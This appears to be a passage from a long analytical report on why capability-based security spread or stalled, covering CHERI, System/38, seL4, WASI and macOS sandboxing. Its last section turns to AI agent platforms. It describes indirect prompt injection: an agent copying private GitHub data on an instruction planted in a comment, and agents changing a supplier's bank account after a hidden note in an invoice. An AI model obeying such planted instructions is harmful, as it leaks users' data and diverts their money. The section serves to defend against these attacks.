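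Ravishankar found that suppliers respond strongly when several buyers show interest together. The programme approached more than 30 organisations and collected 15 signed letters of support. PA Consulting has an interest in reporting success, and a letter of support commits a buyer to much less than an order does.

Britain has subsidised both CHERI hardware and software. Lindsay's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology* describes a £5 million government contract for the chip designer EnSilica, part of a £21 million investment. Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation* (2025) offered developers of CHERI software tools between £200,000 and £1 million for the first stage of a project.

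A company that makes both the chip and the software doesn't need to coordinate with another company, so it can decide based on its combined profit from the two. This is one reason to expect CHERI first in small devices, where one company is more likely to make both.

### The UK government's study

RSM searched business databases for firms in Britain that might design, make or use CHERI chips, and found 394. It warned against reading this figure as a count of Britain's semiconductor companies. RSM also interviewed 18 companies, ran an online survey and projected the growth of the relevant industries to 2035.

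The study's summary says that 136 companies and about 875 people were already involved with CHERI, but its table breaks the 136 down into 94 businesses, 31 universities and 11 public bodies. RSM estimated the number of people by taking an average of seven per organisation from an earlier survey and multiplying it by the 125 businesses and universities. The true number could be quite different, since Arm alone had more than 100 engineers on Morello and some of the small firms had only one to three staff.

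The survey drew 22 valid responses, and 11 of the 14 respondents who answered the question about CHERI had heard of it. An earlier survey with 76 responses found that 26% had at least heard of CHERI. Neither is a good guide to what ordinary companies know, because DSIT and CHERI's supporters helped to publicise the newer survey and the earlier one used similar channels.

RSM concluded that the barriers were "largely economic". It was unclear whether any customers valued security enough to pay for a new commercial processor and for adapting their industry's software. One telecoms interviewee said, "we cannot provide security in a business that doesn't make money".

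This conclusion supports the incentive explanation less clearly than it seems to, because the "economic" barriers include the cost of adapting old software. A phone company that refuses to recompile millions of apps may have weak incentives, high adaptation costs, or both, and the study didn't separate the two.

| Sector | DSIT's forecast in 2024 | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Small embedded and internet-connected devices | First to adopt, perhaps within 2–3 years | Cheap processors and often little old code |
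| Defence | At least 5 years | The government can specify what it buys, but projects are slow |
| Telecoms equipment | Unlikely within 5 years | Thin margins, and hardware that stays in use for years |
| Cars | Unlikely within 5 years | Long design cycles and many suppliers |
| Phones | Unlikely in the near term | High design cost and huge software ecosystems |

Phones were the main target of the government's CHERI programme from the start. Three companies, Apple, Google and Microsoft, controlled the main operating systems, and winning over any two would have opened up about 60% of the market. But RSM put the cost of developing a phone-class processor at hundreds of millions of dollars. CHERI's circuits would also take up chip space needed for features that customers already ask for, such as better cameras and longer battery life. RSM's interviewees agreed that Arm had no economic reason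 to add CHERI unless one of the three companies asked for it.

Defence buyers might need only thousands or tens of thousands of processors, too few to interest a chip designer at consumer prices, but they will pay far more for a chip that solves a particular problem.

### Pilots and public money in 2026

Two years later, the forecast for small devices looks roughly right, though slightly early. The first ICENI chips arrived in March 2026. But according to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), most activity was still evaluation, prototyping and early pilots. Software was maturing quickly and hardware more slowly, and most organisations still depended on prototype chips, development boards or processors simulated on reprogrammable hardware.

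One explanation from the game is that subsidies brought the software forward while chip makers still saw too few paying customers. The Alliance lists "limited commercial demand" among the main barriers, along with a shortage of production chips, skills and standards. But chips take years to design and make, so hardware would probably have lagged even with strong demand.

The Alliance is funded by industry and exists to speed up CHERI's adoption. DSIT funded the assessment (Finney, 2026, *CHERI Adoption Programme*), and a DSIT official has called CHERI "a strategic secure-by-design opportunity for the UK" (Finn, 2026, *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*). Both organisations would like to report progress, so their admission that demand is limited is more credible. Their interests may have influenced the recommendations more than this finding, since the assessment suggests government purchasing, support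 for chip production and more demonstration projects.

In September 2026 ICENI's maker, SCI Semiconductor, raised £5 million from private investors, including two regional investment funds and a cybersecurity investor. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026) reports that the company had more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts. The chief executive called demand "overwhelming", but he was announcing a fundraising round, and the government contracts were worth more than three times the reported orders. The £5 million is also tiny compared with the cost of developing a new phone processor.

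### Standards, and the Cyber Resilience Act

Watson and colleagues argue that buyers can't easily ask for memory safety even when they want it. Suppose a hospital wants infusion pumps that attackers can't take over through memory errors. If it asks for software written in Rust, it excludes a supplier that uses CHERI, and public buyers often have to let different technologies compete. If it asks for "memory safety", a supplier with weak, partial protection can claim to qualify, because buyers and suppliers have no agreed definition or test. The hospital may then leave the requirement out, and suppliers conclude that nobody wants memory safety.

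Watson and colleagues propose to remedy this with a standard that defines levels of protection without naming a product. The hospital could demand "strong memory safety" and accept either Rust or CHERI. Regulators, insurers and courts could use the same definition. The group includes many of CHERI's designers and two people from SCI, who would gain from such rules. But it also includes people from Google, Arm and Microsoft, and the proposal would let rival methods compete with CHERI.

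They expect adoption to be slow even with standards. In their timeline, strong memory safety becomes nearly universal in new security-critical systems between 2028 and 2037, and in other new systems between 2038 and 2047. They also warn that forcing immature technology on industry could discredit the effort.

ETSI, a European standards body, has produced a specification, TS 104 198, that the CHERI Alliance describes as a common language for memory safety. A shared vocabulary may let buyers specify memory safety as a requirement, but they still need a reason to pay for it.

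The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers a stronger reason to care about security. It covers most products with digital parts sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess security risks, avoid shipping products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates during a support period. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and the Act applies in full from December 2027.

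The Act sets goals, such as reducing the damage from an attack, and leaves the method to the manufacturer. It doesn't require memory safety, CHERI or any particular programming language, so manufacturers can keep using C on ordinary chips and send out patches. The Act shifts some of the cost of insecurity back to manufacturers, who have to pay for patching and can be fined for breaking the rules, but it does little to stop companies from waiting for one another to adopt CHERI first.

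Tech.eu reported that SCI's chip would help customers meet many of the Act's reporting requirements. A safer chip might leave a manufacturer with fewer exploited bugs to report, but it would still have to do the reporting itself. Many manufacturers may not be ready for the Act. OpenSSF's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026), based on 843 responses, found that awareness of it had stagnated.

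### The case for waiting

Buyers may be right to wait before adopting CHERI, because software can provide much of the same memory safety on the chips they already own.

Android is the best example. Over about six years, Google switched to writing most new Android code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin. Watson and colleagues report that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's reported vulnerabilities to 24% over the same period. Google didn't have to rewrite all the old code to achieve this. Developers gradually find and fix the bugs in old code, so new code tends to contain more than its share, and writing only the new code in a safe language prevents many of them.

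For the C and C++ code that remains, developers can turn on bounds checks in the standard C++ library. Google did this across much of its software and measured a slowdown of less than 1%. The checks cover the library's own data structures, such as lists and strings, but leave other pointers unprotected.

Arm's memory tagging covers more. The processor gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and stores a matching tag in the pointer. If a program uses a pointer with the wrong tag, the processor can stop it. A stray pointer's tag may match by chance, so tagging makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Tagging is already available in some Arm processors and, according to DSIT's study, is cheaper to adopt than CHERI.

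Fil-C, a modified compiler, makes existing C and C++ programs memory-safe with checks in software. It also protects against misuse of freed memory, which bounds checks don't. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert 2026), a Google engineer's talk at a CHERI conference, quotes estimates that Fil-C programs need one to four times as many processor cycles and perhaps three to six times as much memory. That is far more overhead than CHERI adds on a well-designed processor. But a company with spare computing power and a small program exposed to attack can use Fil-C now, without waiting for a CHERI chip.

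Translating the old code into Rust would avoid these running costs. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. AI could greatly reduce that cost. In early 2025, Watson and colleagues thought it "entirely unclear" when or whether automatic translation would succeed, but language models have become much better at programming since then. In *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, Levine (2026) announced a paper on a method that converts C into poor Rust and then uses a language model to improve it.

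Rebert suggested that the move to memory-safe software might take until 2060, or until 2035 if AI makes the work 10 to 100 times faster, and put a question mark after both dates. A tenfold speed-up starting in 2026 would complete the move before 2030, so the 2035 date seems to allow for a slow start.

If AI progress levels off, Rebert argued, companies will still depend on a great deal of C and C++ that they don't own and can't change, and CHERI can protect it. If AI rewrites most software, he expected CHERI to be less needed but still useful. Operating systems and firmware deal directly with hardware that no language can make safe, and some C and C++ would probably remain. Browsers also translate JavaScript into machine code while it runs, and rewriting the translator in Rust wouldn't guarantee that its output was safe. Rebert works on memory safety at Google and is one of Watson's co-authors,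 so he is unlikely to be hostile to CHERI.

Automation also lowers the cost of moving software to CHERI. *CHERI-PIT* (Musliner 2026) describes a DARPA-funded tool that aims to adapt at least 80% of C and C++ applications automatically. But adapting software was already the easier part of adopting CHERI, and buyers with a better porting tool must still wait for a chip, whereas AI that writes good Rust removes the main cost of moving to Rust.

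### The reply from CHERI's developers

CHERI's developers had answered much of this before Rebert's talk. CHERIoT's *CHERI Myths* accepts that new code is often better written in a safe language. It also accepts that Rust has a real advantage because its compiler makes programmers fix many errors before a product ships, whereas CHERI leaves the bug in place and stops the program when it occurs. In *Rust On CHERIoT*, Marangoni (2026), an SCI engineer, made a similar case for using Rust and CHERI together.

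One argument in the post is that a partial rewrite isn't enough, because a single memory error can let an attacker take over the whole program. The WannaCry ransomware attack, which cost billions of dollars, relied on one such error. This is true of any particular program, but a buyer choosing between imperfect products still benefits from fewer bugs. The argument gets stronger if AI makes the remaining bugs easier to find. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) describes a bug that a language model found and CHERI would have contained. AI also helps defenders find and fix such bugs first, so it isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

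The post also argues that rewriting code takes scarce expertise and time that a company could spend on new features. For example, someone rewriting a video decoder in Rust needs to understand both Rust and video compression. This was a strong objection in 2024, but it depends on the cost of skilled programming, which is the cost AI is most likely to reduce.

Cheaper programming does much less to reduce the risk from other people's code. Researchers using a tool called Rudra found 264 accidental memory-safety bugs in published Rust packages. A malicious package can use Rust's unsafe features to do anything the surrounding program can do. CHERIoT can put the package in a compartment, and a developer can list everything that compartment can reach.

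Compartmentalization is the part of CHERI closest to the original purpose of capabilities, and neither Rust nor memory tagging replaces it. But RSM found that research so far had focused mainly on CHERI's memory safety, where software alternatives are strongest. If those alternatives keep improving, CHERI's makers will have to persuade buyers to pay for compartmentalization rather than memory safety.

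## Where capability designs did spread

Most of the systems described so far faced several obstacles, so their failures don't show which one mattered most. Some capability designs did reach large numbers of users, and any obstacle they shared with the failed systems can't have been fatal on its own. IBM built capabilities into a line of business computers, a carmaker ships the seL4 kernel, cloud companies run programs through the WASI interface, and Mac users grant access to files by choosing them in a window. Each of these either is only partly a capability system or uses capabilities where few people see them.

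### IBM's tagged pointers

IBM announced the System/38, a machine for databases and business transactions, in 1978 and delivered it in 1980. Levy's chapter *The IBM System/38* describes how programs reached every object on it, from message queues to database records, through 16-byte pointers. Each 32-bit word of memory had a hidden tag bit. When a program stored a pointer with a special pointer instruction, the hardware turned on the tags on the pointer's four words. As in CHERI, an ordinary write to any of those words turned off its tag and made the pointer unusable.

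The tags also had to be stored on disk, because the System/38 had a single-level store like the one in KeyKOS. IBM added an 8-byte header to each 512-byte page on disk. The header recorded whether the page contained pointers and where the first one was, and the hardware saved the tags in unused bytes of that pointer.

The machine had two kinds of pointer, and only the authorised kind was a capability. Suppose Ann owns a payroll file and passes Ben's program a pointer to it. An authorised pointer contains access rights, so Ben's program can use the file immediately, and Ann can't withdraw that access for as long as the file exists. An unauthorised pointer only identifies the file. The machine checks Ben's user profile each time his program uses the pointer, so the program can't use the file until Ann grants Ben access, and she can revoke it later.

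The System/38 therefore mixed capabilities with access lists from the start. It also let a program run with both its owner's and its caller's authority, the combination that caused the trouble with Tymshare's compiler.

The AS/400 replaced the System/38 in 1988 and sold far better. *Capability Based Addressing* (Carr, 1998), a post to a users' mailing list, contains a forwarded message from "Frank", evidently Frank Soltis, the AS/400's architect. Frank wrote that IBM had removed the capabilities from pointers in all user code to get C2 certification, a US government security rating. "Thus, the AS/400 is NOT a capability-based machine," he wrote, although the operating system's own code still used capabilities.

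The difficulty was probably revocation, because C2 systems had to let owners control access user by user, and nobody could cancel an authorised pointer. The message doesn't specify which C2 requirement caused the problem.

Later documentation fits this account. According to MC Press Online's *A Close Study of i5/OS Machine Interface (MI) Pointers*, the pointers have space for access rights, but only system programs and IBM's internal code can fill it. For ordinary users, IBM describes identity checks that start with the user's own permissions, then move to those of the user's group and the public. IBM's later processors kept the tags, and an ordinary write to any part of a pointer still cleared them, according to *The PowerPC AS Tagged Memory Extensions*. Customers' programs still had references they couldn't forge, but those references no longer carried permission.

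IBM could make such a change because it controlled the hardware, the operating system and the compilers. System/38 compilers produced an intermediate language, which the machine translated into its own hidden instructions. IBM could therefore redesign the layers underneath without making customers rewrite their programs. At first IBM offered only COBOL and RPG III, two business languages whose programmers had little reason to handle memory addresses and did not need to know what a capability was.

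IBM sold hundreds of thousands of AS/400s, but most buyers never had capabilities in their own programs, so those sales are poor evidence that customers wanted capabilities.

### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel uses capabilities for everything. It is a microkernel, so file systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

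When the machine starts, the kernel keeps a small, fixed amount of memory and gives the first process capabilities to all the rest. That process creates everything else. To start a new thread, for example:

1. The process uses its capability to a block of unused memory and asks the kernel to turn some of it into a thread object.
2. The kernel returns a capability to the new object.
3. The process can derive a copy with fewer rights and pass it to another process.
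4. If it later revokes the original, the derived copies stop working too, and the memory becomes available again.

This allows revocation, which IBM's authorised pointers lacked. It also stops programs from making the kernel run out of memory, because a program must supply the memory for any new kernel object it requests.

seL4 is best known for its proofs. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires. According to Heiser, this took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Later proofs showed that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel can prevent one program from reading or altering another's data without permission. Heiser considers capabilities critical to the proof about reading data, because they make it possible to track exactly which process can reach which object.

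The proofs assume that the hardware and boot code work correctly, and they don't rule out leaks through timing. They have covered only single-core configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026 the proof of confidentiality was finished for 64-bit Arm processors, and a version for systems with strict deadlines was proved correct on RISC-V. Release 17.0.0 then fixed problems in code the proofs didn't cover, several of which Anthropic had reported.

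The largest documented commercial use is in cars. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes SkyOS-M, an operating system that the Chinese carmaker NIO built on seL4. It went into mass production in September 2024 in the L60, an electric car from NIO's ONVO brand. Qu's figure of more than 600,000 vehicles covers all versions of SkyOS, including several without seL4. Autocango's *Refreshed ONVO L60 Features SkyOS Operating System and Shenji Chip* (2026) reports that ONVO delivered 12,029 vehicles in May 2026. It doesn't say how many of them use seL4, but the total number of vehicles using seL4 so far is probably at least in the tens of thousands.

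Other uses are more specialised. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists a voice system that air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016. Apple devices don't belong in a count of capability systems, though people sometimes include them, which makes the total much larger. Their security processor, the Secure Enclave, uses a customised L4 kernel from the same family as seL4, but early L4 kernels had no capabilities and Apple's description doesn't mention any.

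### What NIO's developers had to learn

NIO controlled the car and most of its software, but it still wanted POSIX compatibility. *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy, 2024) describes a layer that imitates the Linux system calls used by a standard C library. This layer helped application teams adopt SkyOS-M and reuse existing code without learning about seL4.

The POSIX layer had overhead similar to KeyNIX's. Mapping a file into memory took several messages between the process server and the file server, and the NIO engineers concluded that POSIX and a system of separate servers don't work efficiently together. They still shipped the layer, which had to support only the calls NIO's own applications needed, whereas Starnix has to imitate whatever an Android app might use.

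Developers of the operating system itself had a harder time. Shen and colleagues wished they had all watched a university course on the subject and read the seL4 manual, because there were "just too many new concepts to digest". Qu reported that the team grew from two or three people to about 40 and that experienced microkernel developers were scarce. Testing found around 3,000 defects, but only two were in the kernel, both in unverified code for multiple processor cores.

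Heiser says that the shortage of expertise "is clearly inhibiting seL4's uptake". Most successful deployments either involved seL4's creators closely or came from companies that hired several graduates of his university. This is stronger evidence for the unfamiliarity explanation than the remarks about KeyKOS, because it comes from teams trying to ship products. But capabilities are only part of the difficulty, because seL4 also has no file system, network software or device drivers, and a team has to build or obtain all of these before its first application can run.

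Heiser's group responded with LionsOS, a set of components for embedded devices. The designer chooses the components and specifies which may communicate, without having to handle capabilities explicitly. This works because the structure of an embedded device rarely changes after it ships.

Old software can run in a virtual machine on top of seL4. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a satellite project that starts with all the existing flight software in one virtual machine. Developers then move applications out one at a time, which protects each one from the rest, and the software works at every stage. KeyNIX offered a similar starting point, but Key Logic closed before anyone could try the gradual move on a commercial system.

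The programme for the same summit describes a deadlock much like CHERI's, in which investors in formal verification tools, their customers and regulators all wait for one another. The European standard for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act may offer a way out. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation reported that its drafters had accepted her proposals to include formal verification among the ways to reduce security risks. This would favour seL4 because of its proofs rather than directly because of its capabilities.

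### WASI and directories handed over in advance

WebAssembly is a compact program format that browsers have supported since 2017. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls. It can only call functions supplied by its host, the software that runs it. In 2019 Mozilla announced WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, for use outside browsers. WASI drew on CloudABI, and because WebAssembly programs had no ambient authority, its designers didn't have to remove any.

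Suppose Ann wants to run a program called report.wasm on the files in one directory. Using Wasmtime, a widely used host, she types

`wasmtime --dir=data report.wasm`

1. Wasmtime opens the directory data with Ann's authority and gives the program a descriptor for it.
2. The program calls open() with the path data/june.txt, as it would on Unix.
3. The program's C library recognises the first part of the path. It turns the call into a request for june.txt beneath the descriptor that Wasmtime supplied.
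4. Wasmtime checks that the path doesn't lead out of the directory, then opens the file.

If the program tries to open /home/ann/letter.txt, the library finds no descriptor that covers the path, so the call fails. Many simple programs only need recompiling because programmers can keep using path names, as they can in Fuchsia.

WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, adopted the component model, a way to combine WebAssembly programs written in different languages. Each component declares the functions it needs and the ones it offers. Each also has its own table of handles to files and other resources. A component can give a handle to another component or lend it for a single call. The photo program in the CHERI example could lend its decoder one open image this way. Later work has focused on version 0.3, which adds built-in support for asynchronous calls, so a program can do other work while it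 waits for a result.

Some WASI functions, such as those that read the clock, need no handle, though the host can still withhold them or substitute its own versions. How much protection WASI provides depends on the host and on the person who starts the program. The version of WASI in Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript on servers, lacks the file system protections of some other hosts, according to its documentation. A user who hands over the root directory gives the program ambient authority over the whole disk.

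WASI is used mainly in cloud services that run customers' code. Fastly uses it to run programs close to website visitors, and Shopify uses it for code that customises online shops. There is no good count of WASI programs, but most server software still runs in Linux containers, and browsers have no built-in support for WASI.

A W3C standards group develops WASI, and no single company controls it, though each cloud company decides what its own host supplies. Developers had to recompile their programs for WebAssembly anyway, so WASI did not have to run old program files. There was still pressure to support existing source code. WASI lacked Unix's fork(), which copies a running process, and its first version offered little support for network connections. In 2023 Wasmer, a company with a rival host, introduced WASIX, an extension that supplies processes, threads and networking for existing Unix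 programs.

### The file chooser on the Mac

WASI requires someone to decide in advance which files a program will need. A text editor can't work that way, because its user may want to open any document. Apple dealt with this in the App Sandbox, which it introduced in 2011 and has required for programs in the Mac App Store since June 2012.

A sandboxed editor starts with access to its own folder and some shared system files. When Ann wants to open a letter:

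1. The editor asks macOS to show the standard window for opening files.
2. A separate system process supplies the window. This process can list Ann's files, but the editor can't.
3. Ann selects letter.txt.
4. macOS adds that file to what the editor's sandbox allows and tells the editor its path.
5. The editor opens the letter. Ann's other documents remain closed to it.

Apple calls the mechanism Powerbox. Designers of capability systems use "powerbox" for any trusted component that gives a program access in response to a user's choice, such as the one in CapDesk.

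The result isn't quite a capability, because the editor receives a path and opens the letter by name, and the permission belongs to the whole process. A malicious library inside the editor could therefore open the letter too. To use the letter again after a restart, the editor has to save a bookmark that macOS can verify. Developers can also request broader permissions, such as access to the Downloads folder or the network.

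Apple controlled the operating system, the standard file window and the store. Many applications already used that window, so Apple could change how it worked internally without asking developers to redesign their programs. Applications that opened files without asking the user were harder to adapt. Panic, a Mac software company, removed its web development program Coda from the store in 2014 because of the sandbox. Developers who sell outside the store can still skip the sandbox.

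Web browsers had used the same idea since the 1990s. A page with an upload button can read the file a visitor selects but can't search the rest of the disk. If browsers are included, the file chooser is probably the most widely used application of capability ideas.

### Conditions the cases share

| Case | Who set the rules | Existing software | Who had to understand capabilities | Main attraction |
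|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/38 | IBM | Business programs in COBOL and RPG | Mostly IBM's engineers | A business computer with a built-in database |
| seL4 in cars | NIO | Mostly NIO's own, with a partial POSIX layer | Operating system developers | Reliability |
| WASI | Each host's operator | Recompiled for WebAssembly | Mostly developers of hosts and libraries | Portable programs that start quickly |
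| Mac file chooser | Apple | Many applications already used Apple's window | Apple's engineers | Sales through the store |

None of these systems had to run many old programs unchanged while also taking away their authority. A few specialists learned the theory so that other developers didn't have to. CHERIoT's device makers and the cryptocurrency companies that use Hardened JavaScript fit this pattern. Relying on specialists can still slow adoption when they are scarce, as the experience of the seL4 teams shows.

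Customers also had a reason besides capabilities to adopt each system. Few AS/400 buyers or Mac users were looking for capabilities, so a platform can spread despite weak demand for them if it offers something else people want.

The effects of controlling a platform and of not having to support old software are harder to separate, because a company that controls a platform can often decide which old programs to support. WASI has no single owner but didn't have to run existing program files, and it spread anyway, which suggests that old software is the more important obstacle. But WASI is only one case, and all four cases were chosen because they spread.

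Google's unexplained decision to drop Fuchsia's support for its own smart speakers may be a counterexample. The AS/400 is a clearer one. IBM controlled the whole machine, its customers didn't need to learn the theory, and the platform sold well, but IBM still removed capabilities from user programs to meet a security standard that government buyers cared about. The problem was probably that IBM's design had no way to revoke an authorised pointer.

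## Agent platforms: compatibility and retrofit cost

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions and then carries them out, and an agent platform connects it to files, accounts and tools. Many of those tools are old, and most of the accounts are with services that other companies built for people and ordinary programs. So although agent platforms are new, they might still have to work with old programs, a problem that the capability systems that spread mostly avoided.

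### How a typical agent gets its authority

An agent works in a loop. The platform sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. If the model requests a tool, the platform runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model answers in text. The model has no authority of its own, so the agent's abilities depend on the platform's authority. In late 2026 that authority usually comes from a shell, account tokens and tool servers.

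Many agents can run shell commands under the user's account. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a mode that asks before its file tools touch anything outside the folder where the user started it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this boundary is only a permission prompt, so an approved shell command "can still write anywhere your user account can". Users who want the operating system to restrict shell commands have to turn on a sandbox. According to a University of Vermont guide, the sandbox covers those commands and any processes they start, but not Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, which follows rules that Claude Code enforces itself.

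For online accounts, the platform holds tokens, which are secret strings that a service issues when the user approves access. A token resembles a capability, but it often covers far more than one task needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. While reading comments on a public project, the agent found an instruction to copy data from private projects into a public one. Its token gave it access to all of these projects, and it followed the instruction.

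Tool servers offer an agent functions such as searching a mailbox. Most platforms reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers on the user's machine should take their credentials from the environment, which is the settings and secrets they inherit from the program that started them. Remote servers can use tokens with scopes, which are labels such as "files:read". If a token doesn't cover an operation, the platform should request a new one with the old scopes plus the missing ones, so an agent's authority tends to grow as it works.

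An agent platform also combines the authority of all the servers it connects to. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal from the security-tool vendor Semgrep, gives the example of a platform connected to servers for files, databases, email and a shell. Text in an email can then lead the model to use the shell. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to supply broad tools and credentials at the start.

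Security researchers call such hidden instructions indirect prompt injection. The instructions turn the agent into a confused deputy, and the attacker only has to describe the target in ordinary language.

### Prototypes that give agents less authority

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that checks every call an agent makes against permissions the user has granted. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar, and supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs.

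1. The agent calls the calendar with the dates it wants to see.
2. AC4A intercepts the call, and the calendar's function translates it into "read June 2026".
3. AC4A subtracts each permission Ann has granted from this requirement. She hasn't granted any yet, so the whole requirement remains and AC4A blocks the call.
4. Ann grants permission to read June, and the agent tries again. Nothing remains after the subtraction, so the call succeeds.

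A request for 15 June to 15 July would still fail, because the first half of July would remain uncovered. Adding an event in June would also fail, because Ann granted only read access.

AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a page to resources, and AC4A covers the parts the agent isn't allowed to see. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible.

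AC4A isn't strictly a capability system, because the agent names a resource in text and AC4A looks up the permission separately. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent that was allowed to change one event could later delete another event on the same day.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses short-lived tokens to authorize tool calls. A wrapper around the MCP servers submits each proposed call to a policy engine. If the call passes, the engine signs a token for that action, and a separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The engine also checks how the recipient was specified, accepting one that the user's request supports and rejecting one that appeared only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent read.

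Alhindi's system is closest to the older capability systems. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment on the seL4 kernel and starts with no access to the others. An agent can call a tool only through a channel that the designer gave it. The bank tool has separate channels for approving and making payments, so the designer can give each channel to a different agent.

TACIT (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026) puts the restrictions in a programming language, as Joe-E did. The agent writes short programs in a restricted form of Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a capability it shouldn't have. Confidential files arrive in a sealed container. The agent's code can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities and therefore cannot send the data anywhere.

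CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. According to Alhindi, the trusted model that writes the plan receives only the user's request. An interpreter records the source of every value, so a policy can block a payment if the recipient's name came from an email.

### Task success and overhead

Three of these projects measured how often restricted agents finished their tasks. In the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent attempts office tasks with an attacker's instructions hidden in the data. In SWE-bench Lite, the agent tries to fix bugs in real software.

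| Prototype and model | Test | Tasks completed, unrestricted → restricted | Successful attacks, unrestricted → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo, under attack | 75.7% → 75.0% | 33.2% → 0% |
| Agents on seL4, GPT-4o mini | Two parts of AgentDojo, under attack | 46% → 43% | 48% → 7% |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite, no attacks | 43.3% → 41.7% | |

AgentCap's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds each, far less than a call to the model. TACIT compiled a typical program in under a second. In tests of simulated customer service, between 0.3% and 7.9% of TACIT's programs needed rewriting after a compiler error, and its agents completed slightly more tasks than agents using ordinary tool calls. Alhindi didn't measure speed, because the system ran on an emulated processor. Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a game and a flight booking but reported neither success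 rates nor timings.

The restrictions hurt task completion more than speed. With no attack under way, AgentCap reduced GPT-5.4's success rate on AgentDojo by 7.2 percentage points. The success rate of the agents on seL4 fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi found that this difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real drop.

These results probably overstate how well the prototypes would work in practice, because the designers knew what the agents would have to do, whereas an office worker's requests are much harder to predict. Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. Alhindi gave each agent exactly the functions that AgentDojo's own solution used, and called this a best case.

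Every attack that still succeeded on seL4 used only functions the task required. In about half of them, the agent needed the function for sending money to pay a bill, and the attack used it to send money to the attacker. A capability to pay only the account of the supplier that issued the bill would have stopped those attacks, but the benchmark's payment function accepts any recipient.

### The month's invoices

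Suppose Ann receives her invoices by email and tells an agent on a typical platform, "Summarise this month's invoices and send the result to the accountant."

1. The platform starts the agent under Ann's user account. It connects to her mail, calendar and bank with tokens she approved weeks ago.
2. The model searches her mailbox and reads the messages that look like invoices. It uses a shell command to extract text from the attachments.
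3. It looks up the accountant's address in her contacts.
4. It calls the mail server's sending function, with the address and the summary as text. The mail server checks only that Ann's token allows sending.

If one of the invoices contains a hidden instruction to send Ann's tax records to a stranger, the model may ignore it. If the model follows the instruction, the platform already has the authority to send the records.

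A capability-secure platform could do the same job with ideas from the prototypes.

1. A trusted window, outside the model's control, asks Ann to confirm the month and choose the accountant from her contacts.
2. The platform creates a capability to read this month's invoice details and another to send one message to the accountant. It starts the agent with only these two and a connection to the model.
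3. The agent uses the first capability to call an extractor, a small program that searches the mail and returns each invoice's number, supplier and total.
4. The agent writes the summary and sends it with the second capability. The sending function has no recipient field, and the capability stops working after one message.

| | Typical agent | Capability-secure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's mail | All of it | Three details from each of this month's invoices |
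| Ann's files | Anything her account can read or change | None |
| Possible recipients | Anyone | The accountant, once |
| Calendar and bank | Whatever the tokens allow | None |
| Internet | Anything a shell command can reach | The model only |

Alhindi tested an extractor like this with a team of agents that processed supplier invoices. One email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In the original team, one agent read the mail and passed text on to the others. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and that agent changed the account in seven. When Alhindi replaced the mail-reading agent with an extractor that contained no model, the note did not reach any agent in another 40 runs.

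Real invoices come in many layouts, and a simple extractor would miss some of them. Ann could let a model read the full text instead, but then instructions hidden in an invoice could reach it. The agent still couldn't send her tax records, because it wouldn't have them, but it could tell the accountant that a supplier had new bank details. If the accountant believed it, the attacker would get paid without the agent having access to a bank.

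The capability design also requires Ann to make more choices at the start. If she then asks whether she has paid these invoices, the agent needs a new capability to read her bank records, while the typical agent can answer immediately.

### Does the POSIX obstacle return?

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from existing command-line programs. A coding agent may run git, a compiler and a project's tests, all of which rely on opening files by name. TACIT lets an agent start programs from an approved list, but Odersky and colleagues concede that the compiler's guarantee doesn't cover what those programs do. seL4 has no POSIX environment, and most agent software can't itself run in seL4 compartments without changes, so Alhindi's agents ran in a small version of Python.

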